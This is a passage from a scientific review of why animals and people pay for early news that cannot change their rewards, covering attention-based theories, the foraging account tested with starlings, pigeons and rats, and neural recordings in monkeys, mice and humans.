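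Most of these people therefore had more than one motive. The experiments at even odds suggest that people want to end uncertainty, since they want news of losses and noises as well as wins. The experiments that vary the odds suggest that people savour good news or are drawn to it for some other reason. A theory that explains both results must include a general desire for answers and a preference for pleasant ones.

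### Attention, curiosity and looking away

Russell Golman and George Loewenstein built such a theory around attention. They assume that a belief affects how people feel in proportion to how much they think about it. Finding something out is surprising, and the surprise makes people think about it more. In *The demand for and avoidance of information*, Golman, Loewenstein and their colleagues divide the desire for an answer into three parts:

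desire for information = instrumental value + curiosity + motivated attention

Curiosity is the benefit of closing an "information gap", a question that someone is thinking about and cannot answer. Motivated attention is the change in how people feel when they think more about what they learn. Curiosity always encourages people to seek information, but motivated attention can discourage them.

Suppose an employee expects a poor review, which is equally likely to feel like −1 or −3 if she gives it her normal attention. The average is −2, and not knowing which it is makes her feel worse by another 0.4, so she feels −2.4 before opening it. If opening the review makes her think about it 50% more, she will feel either −1.5 or −4.5, an average of −3, so she will leave it unopened. If the possible reviews were instead worth +1 and +3, she would feel 1.6 without opening it and an average of 3 after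 opening it, so she would open it. The same person can therefore avoid bad news and seek good news. Eliaz and Spiegler found that many earlier models could not allow this.

Investors tend to check their portfolios when markets are up and not when they are down, a habit economists call the ostrich effect. People also pay more to learn how their intelligence or beauty compares with other people's when they expect a flattering answer.

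Golman, Loewenstein and their colleagues tested the theory in five online experiments with 2,361 people. In one, people tried to solve picture puzzles to win a $2 bonus. Those who failed the last puzzle could click to see its solution, without knowing that it would take ten clicks. Only 32 of these 475 people didn't click at all. People clicked 5.7 times on average when the other puzzles were easy, so that the last was usually the only one that kept them from the bonus, and 4.3 times when the others were hard and they had usually failed several.

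People had already lost the bonus, so the solution could not earn them anything and they had no reward left to savour. Savouring therefore cannot explain why they wanted to know it, but a desire to fill the gap in their knowledge can. The difference between the groups is weaker evidence, because someone who lost $2 over a single puzzle might also want to check whether the experimenters had marked it fairly. In another of the experiments, people were keener to see their test score when they had reason to expect a good one.

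The theory's weakness is that attention is hard to measure independently, so it can explain either looking at bad news or avoiding it by assuming after the fact that curiosity did or did not outweigh the reluctance to dwell on it. The theory makes firmer predictions when someone else directs people's attention. Reminding people of a question should make them more eager for the answer if they expect it to be pleasant or neutral. If they expect it to be unpleasant, that prediction depends on the extra assumption that bad news adds as much attention for someone already thinking about the question as for someone who is not. An employee who has thought of nothing but her review all week, for example, may have little to lose by opening it, because bad news could hardly make her think about it more.

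## The view that the preference suits foraging in the wild

The explanations so far describe what animals and people want when they choose early news, but not why an animal would come to want something that leaves it with less food. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, offered an answer based on hunting. A predator that realises its prey will get away stops chasing and looks for other prey, so bad news saves it time. In the laboratory, the animal gets the same bad news but has to wait anyway, and it still chooses as if it could leave.

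This view could be true alongside several of the other explanations, because natural selection could have produced animals that behave well in the wild by giving them a liking for cues that signal good news, or a dislike of uncertainty. In a later commentary, Vasconcelos stressed that natural selection, not the animal, does the optimising, so behaviour should be close to ideal only in conditions like those the species evolved in.

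### The value of a chase that can be dropped

Suppose a predator searches for *s* seconds on average before it meets prey, chases it for *t* seconds and catches it with probability *p*. If it succeeds, it spends another *h* seconds handling and eating the prey. If every prey animal provides one unit of food, the predator's rate of feeding is:

rate = p / (s + t + p × h)

The rate rises with *p*, so a predator that finishes every chase should go after the prey it is most likely to catch. By this reasoning, an animal in the standard task should prefer a 50 per cent chance of food to a 20 per cent chance.

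Now suppose that another kind of prey, which the predator catches with probability *q*, shows at the start of the chase whether it will escape. The predator drops the hopeless chases immediately and spends time only on the successful ones:

rate with early news = q / (s + q × (t + h))

Vasconcelos and colleagues then leave out the search time, for reasons that turn out to matter a great deal. Without *s*, the two options are worth:

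informative option = 1 / (t + h)

uninformative option = p / (t + p × h)

The value of the informative option does not depend on the odds *q*, because a predator that catches this prey less often also spends less time chasing it, and the two effects cancel. The informative option is worth more whenever *p* is below 1. If *p* is 0.5 and handling takes no time, it is worth twice as much, because a predator with 10-second chases gets a meal for every 10 seconds of chasing instead of every 20.

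An animal in the laboratory has to wait after bad news, so the first formula is correct there. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that animals use the wrong formula because their ancestors rarely lost time after bad news, and so never evolved a way to count it.

The formula also fits a puzzling result with pigeons. When handling takes no time, the informative option is worth 1/*p* times as much as the other, where *p* is the chance of food. That is eight times as much when the chance is 12.5 per cent, but only 1.14 times when it is 87.5 per cent. Roper and Zentall's pigeons preferred the informative option more strongly when food was less likely, although the pigeons in the 1977 experiment had the opposite tendency.

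### Starlings at long odds

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument on European starlings, using the same odds and ten-second wait as Stagner and Zentall's pigeon experiment. Food followed a fifth of pecks at the informative key and half of those at the uninformative one, and each key changed colour while the bird waited.

By the end of ten daily sessions, six starlings were choosing the informative key 99.9 per cent of the time. The experimenters then made food on that key rarer. The birds' preference did not change when the key gave food 15 per cent of the time, or when it did so 10 per cent of the time and they got 80 per cent less food than they could have. At 5 per cent, they chose the informative key about three-quarters of the time on average, with large differences between birds. When the key never gave food, they switched to the other one.

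The formula correctly predicts the direction of the preference and the indifference to *q*, but not how strong the preference is. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that animals divide their choices in proportion to what the options are worth. An option worth twice as much as the other should then attract two-thirds of choices, not nearly all of them. Some other part of the bird's psychology would have to explain the difference.

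To check whether the starlings had chosen badly because they misjudged the odds, the experimenters sometimes let them choose between the colours themselves. The birds picked the good-news colour over the uninformative colours 83 to 89 per cent of the time, and the bad-news colour over the uninformative ones only 4 to 6 per cent of the time. They knew which colours were worth having, but still chose the key that usually produced the worst one.

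On other trials only one key was available, and the time a bird took to peck it predicted which key the bird would choose when both were available. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as a sign that the birds' decisions suit the wild, where animals mostly meet prey one at a time and decide whether to chase it. This is weak evidence for their particular argument, since a bird that preferred a key for any other reason would probably also peck it faster.

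### News that comes late, and no signal of good news

A second experiment used three groups of starlings. The control group did the original task and again chose the informative key almost every time (97.9 per cent).

In another group, the informative colours appeared only after the ten-second wait, just before food either came or did not. These birds chose the informative key less than 1 per cent of the time. They still saw colours that reliably announced the outcome, and the result of their last peck before the food was still certain, so neither a liking for reliable colours nor one for predictable pecks can explain the usual preference. The foraging argument easily explains the reversal, because information that comes at the end of a chase saves no time, so the bird should count the whole wait and choose the key with the better odds of food. However, the late colours also left the birds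 uncertain for longer and gave them less time to savour a coming meal, so the result also fits most of the rival explanations.

The last group had no colour to signal food. When food was coming, the key went dark for ten seconds. These five birds at first strongly preferred the uninformative key, which gave more food. As they learned the task, they switched to the informative key within a few sessions and ended up choosing it 97.7 per cent of the time.

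This counts against theories, such as the simplest form of Zentall's contrast theory, that attribute the preference to a striking good-news cue. Starlings, like the rats in the 2023 experiment, evidently can show the preference without one. But for both species, the absence of the bad-news cue could itself have served as good news. The starlings changed their preference slowly, as one would expect if they had to learn to recognise this signal.

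### Pigeons and the cost of bad news

If time after bad news doesn't count towards an animal's choice, the choice should not depend on how often bad news comes or how long the animal then has to wait. Fortes, Vasconcelos and Machado (2016) tested both predictions with pigeons in *Testing the Boundaries of "Paradoxical" Predictions*. In one experiment they made bad news more and more common, and the birds still preferred the informative option even when the other gave nine times more food. In another they lengthened the bad-news cue each time a pigeon preferred the informative option. The cue eventually lasted at least 200 seconds, compared with ten seconds for the good-news cue, and the pigeons still preferred the informative option when the alternative gave 35 times more food.

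The argument also assumes that animals would leave after bad news if they could. Fortes, Machado and Vasconcelos (2017), in *Do pigeons (columba livia) use information about the absence of food appropriately?*, gave pigeons a way to escape from the bad-news cue, and the pigeons used it. The researchers added ideas from the prey choice model, a standard theory of which prey a predator should pursue. The combined model correctly predicted that pigeons would escape more often when the cues lasted longer and when there was more time between trials.

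These pigeons were therefore sensitive to the time between trials, the laboratory equivalent of search time. This is consistent with the original argument, because Vasconcelos and colleagues allow that animals may consider search time when they judge a single option, and claim only that it does not affect how they compare two.

### When bad news is sometimes wrong

The original model does not cover a cue that usually means no food but occasionally precedes it. A predator would not always abandon a chase that succeeds one time in twenty. In *The paradoxical effect of low reward probabilities in suboptimal choice*, Fortes, Pinto and colleagues (2018) filled this gap by assuming that the more often food follows a cue, the more likely the animal is to pay attention to it, or "engage" with it. This leads to the strange prediction that occasionally giving food after the bad-news cue should make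 the informative option less attractive.

In a simple version of this account, the chance that a pigeon attends to a cue equals the chance that food follows it, and the pigeon counts only the waits and meals it attends to. In 100 visits to the informative option, it sees the good-news cue 20 times and gets 20 meals in 20 waits, or one meal per wait. If food follows the other cue a tenth of the time instead of never, the pigeon attends to 8 of those 80 visits and gets 0.8 of a meal from them on average. Its total is then 20.8 meals in 28 waits, or 0.74 per wait. The option now gives more food but seems worse, because the pigeon counts some waits it used to ignore.

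Fortes and colleagues found that the informative option lost value as they added food. In *Integration and use of information in the suboptimal choice task*, González Díaz (2020) reports that the pigeons took longer to prefer this option but ended up choosing it almost as exclusively as before. They did so even when food followed the "bad-news" cue 37.5 per cent of the time, which made food equally likely on both options. In the simple version above, the informative option would then be worth 0.63 meals per wait and the uninformative one 0.5, so a preference should remain.

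A simple desire to end uncertainty could also explain the lost value, because once food sometimes follows the bad-news cue, the cue no longer settles whether food is coming. The extension is also not fully supported by its own argument about hunting. A predator should continue a chase only if its prospects are better than those of searching elsewhere, which suggests that engagement should begin at some threshold. Fortes and colleagues tried a threshold, but the pigeons' behavior fitted a straight line, which does not follow from that argument.

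González Díaz found that the overall chance of food affects pigeons' choices even when the cues are equally informative. In the original model, it should make no difference if both options have perfectly reliable cues. An earlier experiment by Stagner, Laude and Zentall fits the model better, because pigeons had no preference between two fully informative options when one gave food 20 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent.

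### What it means to ignore bad news

Researchers often say that pigeons ignore the bad-news cue. This could mean that the pigeons never learn what the cue signals, or that they learn it but give it no weight. González and Blaisdell (2021), in *The role of inhibition in the suboptimal choice task*, point out that experiments showing a preference for good news over bad cannot show which is true. In the experiments González Díaz reports, the bad-news cue became inhibitory (it suppressed the pigeons' pecking), and this effect was related to the growth of their preference for the informative option. Laude and colleagues, by contrast, had found that inhibition faded as the preference grew.

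The foraging argument requires animals to understand bad news, since otherwise they could not abandon a chase. They are supposed to ignore only the time that follows it when they value an option. The starlings that rejected the bad-news colour and the pigeons that escaped from it both understood what it meant. Beierholm and Dayan instead attribute the preference to animals losing track of the task during uninformative waits.

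### Whether search time can drop out

Vasconcelos, Machado and Pandeirada (2018), in *Ultimate explanations and suboptimal choice*, reviewed the critical tests of the model and concluded that its assumptions and predictions had all held up. But many of those predictions are not unique to the model. González Díaz notes that an older formula from the psychologist James Mazur gives similar predictions without any reference to hunting. In Mazur's formula, food loses value with delay, but time spent with a bad-news cue does not count towards that delay.

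A more serious problem is that Vasconcelos and colleagues leave out search time. They do so because they assume that a cue's attractiveness is the rate of food while the cue is present divided by the rate in the surroundings as a whole. The rate in the surroundings is the same for both options, so it cancels out. This is a claim about how animals learn, and it does not show that ignoring search time is good for them.

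The claim that the starlings' preference would maximise food if they could use the information is true only when searches are short compared with chases. If the chance of food is 20 per cent with the informative option and 50 per cent with the uninformative one, and the formulas include search time (*s*) but no handling time, the informative option is better only when the search takes less than a third as long as the chase. The starlings waited 10 seconds for food and had 25 seconds between trials. Even if they could have left after bad news and gone straight on to the next interval, the uninformative key would have given them nearly twice as much food per hour.

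The best defence is that wild animals rarely choose between two prey side by side. A predator that meets a single animal has already done the searching and only has to decide whether to chase this one or look for another. If handling takes no time and the predator can drop a failing chase at once, it gets one meal per *t* seconds of chasing. That is better than it can do overall once search time is included, so such a chase is always worth starting. An uninformative chase gives less and may not be worth starting. Ranking prey without regard to search time is thus a good rule for animals that meet them one at a time, but it goes wrong when an experimenter presents two at once.

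Pigeons do not always ignore search time. In McDevitt and colleagues' experiment, they switched to the more profitable option when they had to peck for about 30 seconds before either set of cues could appear. If that pecking counts as search, the full formula predicts the switch but the shortened one does not. Pigeons may count the time they spend working for an option but not the empty time between trials. If so, the model needs two kinds of search time.

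### Rats that could leave

The preference is harder to explain in rats than in birds. Rats show it in a narrower range of conditions, as Anselme and Blaisdell (2024) note in *Differences in paradoxical choice*, and Ojeda's rats gave it up when it meant losing 60 per cent of their food. Ajuwon and colleagues observe that the original model could not account for this, and credit Fortes and colleagues with extending it to cover differences between species.

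Engagement could explain the difference between rats and birds if rats pay more attention to the wait after bad news. Suppose the uninformative option gives food half the time, and a rat counts only half of its waits after bad news. The rat would still prefer an informative option that gave food 40 per cent of the time, a loss of a fifth, but would reject one that gave food 20 per cent of the time, a loss of three-fifths. Ojeda's rats also accepted the smaller loss and refused the larger one.

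An experiment that let rats leave tunnels without food makes this explanation less convincing. In *Rats' performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue*, González-Barriga and Orduña describe a maze in which six rats chose between doors and then ran down tunnels that might lead to food. The sessions lasted 18 hours, and the rats ate only what they found in the maze. They chose the informative door, which gave a 20 per cent chance of food, on only about 6 per cent of free choices. The experimenters then opened an escape route at the entrance to each tunnel. The rats soon used it more than 84 per cent of the time when the tunnel had no food, and never used it otherwise.

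This was the situation the foraging argument describes, because the animals could use bad news and did. But they chose the informative door as rarely as before. An animal that ignored search time and escaped most of its bad news should have preferred that door.

The rats were probably right not to prefer the informative door. The tunnels took only a second or two to run, and after escaping the rats still had to return to the start through another tunnel. When the search is this long relative to the chase, the full formula favours the uninformative door. The rats' choices therefore give little support to the shortcut that Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute to starlings, though they are quite good evidence that rats forage efficiently. The full formula also implies that early news should be worth more when chases are long, which fits Cunningham's finding that rats preferred it when the wait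 for food was long enough. That finding is fragile, though. González-Barriga and Orduña report that a later study from the same laboratory found no preference with waits of 50 seconds.

### Seeds, lotteries and a broader version

Pigeons have some of the strongest preferences for early news, but they mostly eat seeds, which cannot escape. Fortes and colleagues state the argument more broadly to include patches of food, which an animal can leave when it learns they are empty. This broader version is plausible for pigeons but harder to test, because almost any animal sometimes looks for food where there is none, including goldfish, which showed no preference for early news.

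The original argument fits people who pay for lottery results less well. Bennett's card players could not end a round early when the cards went against them, so bad news saved them no time, and a habit of ignoring time would not make them give up money. The formula also doesn't explain why people and monkeys give up more for news when the possible rewards are further apart. It is even less able to explain why the balloon players paid to learn about money they had already missed.

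A broader version of the argument would resemble Bromberg-Martin and Monosov's "value illusion", in which animals and people want information because it is usually useful. This version accounts for the lotteries, but it lacks the exact predictions about odds and waiting times that made the foraging argument worth testing.

The preference may also be learned rather than evolved. The starlings were adults caught in the wild, where each had spent its life leaving places without food. They could have learned there that they lose little time after bad news. Raising starlings by hand, with some free to leave after bad news and others always made to wait, would help to test this. Both groups should have the preference if it is inherited, but if it is learned, the birds that have always had to wait should choose the key with more food.

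## What dopamine and habenula neurons encode

Whether animals inherit or learn the preference for information, something in their brains has to make the informative option more attractive. Choices show only the result of that process, and most fit more than one explanation. Recordings from neurons can show some of the steps in that process, such as whether neurons that respond to cues predicting water also respond to cues predicting information, or whether a response grows with uncertainty. They are less useful for showing why the brain values information, because a neuron that signals how much an animal wants something may respond the same way whatever the reason.

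### A burst for the promise of information

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded from 47 midbrain neurons while their two monkeys looked at coloured targets that did or did not lead to informative cues. They identified the cells as dopamine neurons by their slow, irregular firing and broad electrical spikes, but called them "presumed" because the electrode could not detect which chemical a cell released.

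The neurons' responses to the cues and the water matched the theory of reward prediction errors. The new finding was their response to the targets, which appeared just before the cues. On some trials only one target appeared, so the monkey had nothing to choose. One typical neuron fired a burst when that target was the informative colour and fired below its usual rate when it was the uninformative colour. A neuron that signalled only errors in predicting water should have responded equally to both colours.

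The difference was modest. In a randomly chosen pair of trials, one with each colour, the average neuron fired faster on the informative trial about 61 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. The difference was larger in monkey V, which had the stronger preference for information, than in monkey Z. In monkey Z, it was larger on days when the monkey chose information more often. The neurons' responses to the cues and the water showed no such relationship with the monkeys' choices, so the neurons were probably not just more active overall when a monkey was more motivated. This is reasonable evidence that the response reflects how much the monkey wants information, not just whether information is available, though comparing two monkeys gives only one data point and the day-to-day correlation was moderate.

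It is also unclear whether the monkeys learned to choose the informative colour because of the bursts, or whether the bursts reflected a preference that had already formed elsewhere in the brain.

The researchers selected the 47 neurons from a group of 108, keeping only those that looked like dopamine neurons, could be recorded for long enough and clearly responded to the amount of water. The study therefore shows that neurons that signal the amount of water often signal information too, but not whether other dopamine neurons signal information alone. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also acknowledged that their results did not explain why information has value.

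### When the information is itself a surprise

Dopamine neurons get some of their signals from the lateral habenula, a small structure that inhibits them. Habenula neurons respond in the opposite way to dopamine neurons, firing more when things are worse than expected and less when they are better. In 2011 the same two researchers reported recordings from the habenula in monkeys doing a version of the task with three targets. One target always led to an informative cue, one did so half the time, and one never did. The monkeys preferred them in that order.

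Niv and Chan (2011) explain in *On the value of information and other rewards* that the habenula neurons fired less when a target signalled that information was coming and more when it signalled that none was. The size of these responses implied that the information was worth as much as 0.17 millilitres of water, although it came only about two seconds before the drink.

The 50 per cent target matters because it is the only one of the three that leaves the monkey unsure whether the next cue will be informative. An informative cue is then a pleasant surprise and an uninformative one a disappointment, separately from anything the cue indicates about the water. This difference between the information received and the information expected is called an information prediction error. "Information" here means whether the cue is informative, not a number of bits.

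Some arithmetic shows what to expect. The drink was either 0.88 or 0.04 millilitres, an average of 0.46. Suppose that an informative cue is worth an extra 0.17, whatever it announces. The three targets are then worth:

100% target = 0.46 + 0.17 = 0.63

50% target = 0.46 + ½ × 0.17 = 0.545

0% target = 0.46

The cue that announces a big drink is worth 0.88 + 0.17 = 1.05. It exceeds expectations by 0.42 after the 100 per cent target and by 0.505 after the 50 per cent target. The cue for a small drink falls short by 0.42 after the 100 per cent target and by 0.335 after the 50 per cent target, where the unexpected information partly offsets the bad news. An uninformative cue falls short by 0.085 after the 50 per cent target and matches expectations after the 0 per cent target.

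An uninformative cue excited the habenula neurons only when the monkey might have received an informative one. After the 50 per cent target, the cue for a big drink reduced their firing more than it did after the 100 per cent target, and the cue for a small drink increased it less. The neurons apparently added surprises about information to surprises about water on a common scale.

### The same responses without a value for information

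Iigaya and colleagues reproduced these results with a model that gives information no value. In their model, surprising good news strengthens savouring, so the cue for a big drink is worth more than the water itself. This alone makes the 100 per cent target worth more than the 50 per cent target, and the 50 per cent target worth more than the 0 per cent target. On this account, the apparent information prediction error is an ordinary reward prediction error in an animal that counts savouring as part of its reward.

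A simplified calculation shows why the recordings fit both accounts. Suppose the 100 per cent target is again worth an extra 0.17, but all of this comes from the good-news cue. That cue appears on only half of the trials with the 100 per cent target, so it has to be worth an extra 0.34. The prediction errors, in millilitres of water, are:

| Cue and the target before it | Any informative cue has extra value | Only the good-news cue has extra value |
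|---|---|---|
| Big drink, after 100% target | +0.42 | +0.59 |
| Big drink, after 50% target | +0.505 | +0.675 |
| Small drink, after 100% target | −0.42 | −0.59 |
| Small drink, after 50% target | −0.335 | −0.505 |
| Uninformative, after 50% target | −0.085 | −0.085 |
| Uninformative, after 0% target | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, changing the target from 100 to 50 per cent raises the error by 0.085 for both informative cues. The main evidence for information prediction errors consists of such differences, so it cannot show which column is right. In the full model, the good-news cue is worth somewhat more after the 50 per cent target because it is more surprising there, but the overall pattern is similar.

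The same problem affects the other explanations. If the good-news cue is a strong conditioned reinforcer and the monkey savours nothing, the second column still applies. If monkeys sometimes lose interest after uninformative cues, as Beierholm and Dayan suggested, the uninformative cue would be worth less than 0.46. Subtracting 0.17 from its value gives exactly the errors in the first column. On this arithmetic, the habenula recordings do not count against this idea, though they may give it no special support.

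The two columns do differ in the overall size of the errors. A big drink after an uninformative cue exceeds expectations by 0.88 − 0.46 = 0.42. The good-news cue after the 100 per cent target produces an error of the same size in the first column and a larger one in the second. Iigaya and colleagues point out that their model can produce this larger error. Comparing neurons' responses to the cue and the drink would be a useful test, but a difficult one, because a neuron could respond differently to a picture and to water in the mouth for reasons unrelated to value.

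The model of Iigaya and colleagues works only if surprise strengthens savouring, because ordinary savouring would make all three targets equally attractive. The monkeys also waited only 2.25 seconds, which leaves little time to savour, and the men in the picture experiments were indifferent at such short waits. Iigaya and colleagues attribute the men's indifference to dread of a blank screen, whereas the monkeys always got at least a sip of water. This explanation is reasonable, but the model shows only that savouring could have produced the recordings. They chose most of its settings by hand and found that a wide range of them worked, so the model's match to the recordings does not identify what the monkeys felt.

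### How would the brain know what information is worth?

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka described their data by adding a bonus to the value of informative cues. Another difficulty, raised by Niv and Chan, is that this does not explain how the brain sets the size of the bonus. The size cannot depend only on how much uncertainty the cue removes, because the value people place on information also depends on how large the reward is and when it will come.

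In the standard theory of learning, prediction errors teach an animal what things are worth, and those values determine later prediction errors. Only rewards can introduce new value into this process. If water is the only reward, an animal with enough practice should value all three targets equally, because they lead to the same amount of water. But the habenula neurons signalled a difference in value between the targets, which their own signals could not have taught the animal according to this theory.

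Anticipation would give the bonus a sensible size, because anticipation depends on the reward and the wait. But Niv and Chan thought the brain might be unable to learn the value of anticipation from prediction errors like these, and concluded that either the theory of learning needs to change or another mechanism calculates the value. The model Iigaya and colleagues published five years later changes the theory by including savouring in a cue's value, and Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's bonus changes it by including information. Both changes assume the extra value, and Iigaya and colleagues say researchers still have to find out how the brain calculates and represents anticipation.

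### Neurons that wait for an answer

If another part of the brain supplies the extra value, recordings might identify it. In *A neural network for information seeking*, White, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2019) studied three connected areas in monkeys: the anterior cingulate cortex near the front of the brain, part of the striatum, and the pallidum. The striatum and pallidum belong to the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions.

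Monkeys saw pictures that signalled a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent chance of juice. Many neurons in parts of the cortex, striatum and pallidum changed their firing increasingly as the outcome approached. Firing usually rose in the cortex and striatum and often fell in the pallidum. The change was largest at 50 per cent and smallest at 0 and 100 per cent, when the outcome was certain. Anticipation of juice alone does not explain this pattern, because the change was smaller before certain juice than before a 50 per cent chance of juice.

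White and colleagues then separated when the monkeys learned the outcome from when they received it. Some pictures led to an informative cue after one second, and any juice came two seconds after that. Others led to a meaningless cue at the same point, so the monkeys did not know the outcome until the juice came or didn't. Of 154 neurons that responded to uncertainty, 65 specifically anticipated the informative cue. A typical one fired increasingly before the informative cue and went quiet afterwards. On the other trials, it did not respond to the meaningless cue, and its firing increased before the juice was due.

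The monkeys' gaze followed a similar pattern. Just before an informative cue, the monkeys were more likely to be looking at the picture that meant a 50 per cent chance of juice than at the one that meant certain juice, even though they were hardly licking. The neurons' activity started to change well before the monkeys looked towards the picture or away from it, so the change was not just a response to seeing the picture more clearly.

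To test whether these areas influence behaviour, White and colleagues used a drug to silence small parts of the striatum or pallidum on one side of the brain. The monkeys had to look at a picture to make the next cue appear, and they normally looked faster when that cue would be informative. After the injections, this difference shrank for pictures on the side of the screen opposite the injection. It did not change in 26 control sessions. Silencing the striatum slowed looks towards informative pictures, while silencing the pallidum sped up looks towards uninformative ones. A general loss of motivation would not have made the monkeys faster, so these areas probably help monkeys act on the prospect of information.

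This is the neural evidence that best fits the view that knowing is a reward in itself. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that monkeys look forward only to reward, because certain juice should then have had the strongest effect. It fits better with a more careful theory in which monkeys look forward to pleasant surprises. Their anticipation should then depend on the chance of a win multiplied by how much a win would raise their expectations. This is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at even odds, and about 0.19 at both 25 and 75 per cent. Neurons that signal upcoming good surprises could therefore show the same peak at even odds as neurons that signal an upcoming end to uncertainty.

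Other recordings suggest that the two motives are partly separate in the brain. As Li's monkeys uncovered cues they had not been trained to seek, uncertainty and the prospect of good news independently affected neurons in the parietal cortex, which helps direct attention and gaze. Jezzini and colleagues found neurons in the frontal cortex whose activity anticipated information about either rewards or punishments, but not both. Other neurons, in a single area, combined the two into an overall preference for information.

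### Separate codes in the orbitofrontal cortex

According to *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* (2015), neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, had no systematic tendency to combine the value of information with the value of water. Blanchard and his colleagues recorded there while their monkeys gave up water to see the results of gambles early. Whether a neuron fired more for a larger drink did not predict whether it would fire more or less for information. The monkeys must have combined the two values somewhere in order to choose, and the orbitofrontal cortex was an obvious place to look because many of its neurons respond to the value of what is on offer.

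A decade later, Bussell and colleagues found a similar result in mice. They watched large groups of orbitofrontal neurons through a tiny microscope while the mice learned which odours led to information. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute reports that about 20 per cent of the neurons behaved differently when the mice expected information. The researchers compared this activity with activity before large and small amounts of water, and found one pattern for the value of water and another for the value of information. Different but overlapping groups of neurons responded to the two kinds of odour.

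These separate codes fit a system that works out the value of an offer in stages, with some neurons encoding the components before others add them up. An animal may also need separate codes to choose what to do, because a thirsty mouse should go for the water and a curious one for the odour, and a single total would not distinguish the two needs. But a separate code for information does not show that the animal wants information for its own sake. An orbitofrontal neuron that responds to the informative odour might reflect a coming end to uncertainty, a chance of good news or the prospect of a more pleasant wait.

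### Adding information and juice together

In their 2024 study, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues looked for where the brain does the adding. They recorded from 375 neurons in the lateral habenula and 294 in the pallidum, which sends signals to the habenula, while two monkeys chose between offers of juice. The monkeys saw the offers one after the other, and in this version of the task each offer also showed when the cue and the juice would come.

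Both areas carried signals about information that followed the monkeys' choices in some detail. The signals were stronger when the amount of juice was uncertain and, like the choices, tracked the standard deviation of the amount more closely than its entropy. The monkeys valued a cue more when it came well before the amount would have been revealed anyway, and many neurons in both areas were also sensitive to this timing. Savouring and a dislike of uncertainty explain the match in timing equally well.

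The areas differed in how they combined these features. The researchers estimated the total value of every offer from each monkey's choices, then measured how much of a neuron's response to the features that total alone could explain, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Many habenula neurons scored close to 1, while pallidal neurons were spread across the whole range. One pallidal neuron, for example, responded to information, more strongly when there was more uncertainty to resolve, but did not respond to the juice. Another responded to the juice but not to the information. If the researchers had varied only the juice, this second neuron would have seemed to signal total value, which is a good reason to be cautious about experiments that vary one feature at a time.

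The habenula's signals also predicted choices. When a neuron responded to an offer as if it were worth less than usual, the monkey was less likely to choose it, particularly if it was the second offer. To test whether the habenula affects choices, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues passed a weak electric current through it for half a second just after an offer appeared. Stimulation during the second offer made both monkeys choose that offer less often, reducing its value by the equivalent of 0.164 millilitres of juice for one monkey and 0.036 for the other. Stimulation during the first offer had no reliable effect, perhaps because the monkeys had time to look at that offer again.

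This is better evidence of causation than a correlation between firing and choice, although the researchers caution that the current could have excited nerve fibres that only pass through the habenula. The habenula's influence on choices may also depend on the task. Earlier work suggested that its neurons respond too slowly to affect quick choices between simple targets, so in those tasks its main role may be to teach the monkey what to choose next time.

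We can learn little about information in particular from the stimulation. It seemed to lower an offer's value by a fixed amount, as one would expect if the current acted on the total value. Nobody has yet shown that changing the habenula's activity can remove a monkey's desire for information without affecting its desire for juice. That may not be possible if the habenula receives only the total. Silencing the neurons that White and colleagues studied came closer, because it weakened the monkeys' attraction to informative pictures, and not simply by making them less keen on juice.

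### Brain scans and a dopamine drug

Brain scans suggest that people also treat information and reward in related ways. Kobayashi and Hsu, in *Common Neural Code for Reward and Information Value*, let people buy information that could help them decide whether to enter a lottery. People's choices reflected both the usefulness of the information and their enjoyment of anticipation. In the striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex, patterns of activity that tracked the value of lotteries also tracked the value of information. Lau and colleagues similarly found that the striatum was more active when people accepted the risk of a shock, whether to learn the secret of a magic trick or to get food.

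These results could be reconciled with the separate codes in the orbitofrontal cortex in two ways. First, scanners measure blood flow, and each point in a scan covers a very large number of neurons, so two neighboring groups of neurons, one for information and one for money, could look like a single shared code. Second, the human studies also examined other parts of the brain, where the code may really be shared.

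Caroline Charpentier and her colleagues used brain scans to separate the desire for good news from a general desire to know. Activity in the brain's dopamine system increased with the opportunity to learn about likely gains, but not about likely losses, and this difference predicted how strongly people preferred good news to bad. The orbitofrontal cortex responded to the opportunity to learn about either. Together, these responses fit the choices of people who want answers in general but want pleasant ones most. The dopamine result also raises doubts about whether dopamine responses simply measure how much an animal wants to know, since the monkeys in the 2009 study could always expect at least a small drink.

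A later study by Iigaya and colleagues, *The value of what's to come* (2020), used brain scans to look for savouring. People chose whether to find out early if something pleasant was coming. During the wait, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked the pleasure of anticipation that the model predicted. Dopamine areas of the midbrain responded to the surprising news that, in the model, strengthens this pleasure, and the hippocampus seemed to link the two. These results fit the theory, and they go further than the habenula recordings because they cover the wait as well as the cue. But the researchers identified savouring by fitting their model, so the activity could instead reflect something else that changes in a similar way during the wait, such as attention to the coming reward.

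These scans show only correlations. In *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking* (2020), Vellani and colleagues tested dopamine's role more directly by giving some people L-DOPA, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, and others a placebo. People who took the placebo sought more information about possible gains than about possible losses, while those who took L-DOPA did not show this difference. The result shows that dopamine affects which news people want, but it does not fit well with either of two simple explanations. If dopamine made all information more attractive, L-DOPA should have increased interest in both gains and losses. If dopamine made good news more exciting, L-DOPA should have widened the difference between them. L-DOPA also acts across much of the brain for hours, so it cannot reproduce the brief bursts that dopamine neurons produce when a monkey sees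 an informative target.

### What the shared signal leaves open

Recordings from monkeys show that, at least in the habenula, neurons encode information on the same scale as juice and water. This common scale lets a monkey give up a fairly consistent amount of drink for early information, so the preference is unlikely to be just a way of breaking ties between options the monkey values equally. The dopamine neurons responded even when the monkey had only one target and no choice to make.

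But a habenula neuron that signals only the total value of an offer would respond in the same way to an end to uncertainty, a cue that has often come before a big drink, and two seconds of pleasant anticipation, because each would add to that total. Recording more neurons in the standard task will not separate these explanations, so experimenters would need to change the task until the explanations predict different totals. For instance, they could record from the habenula and the areas that send it input during the test with two equally liked juices, and see whether the neurons still signal a higher value for the informative offer when neither cue is good news.

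## Whether the preference is a useful internal reward for a limited agent

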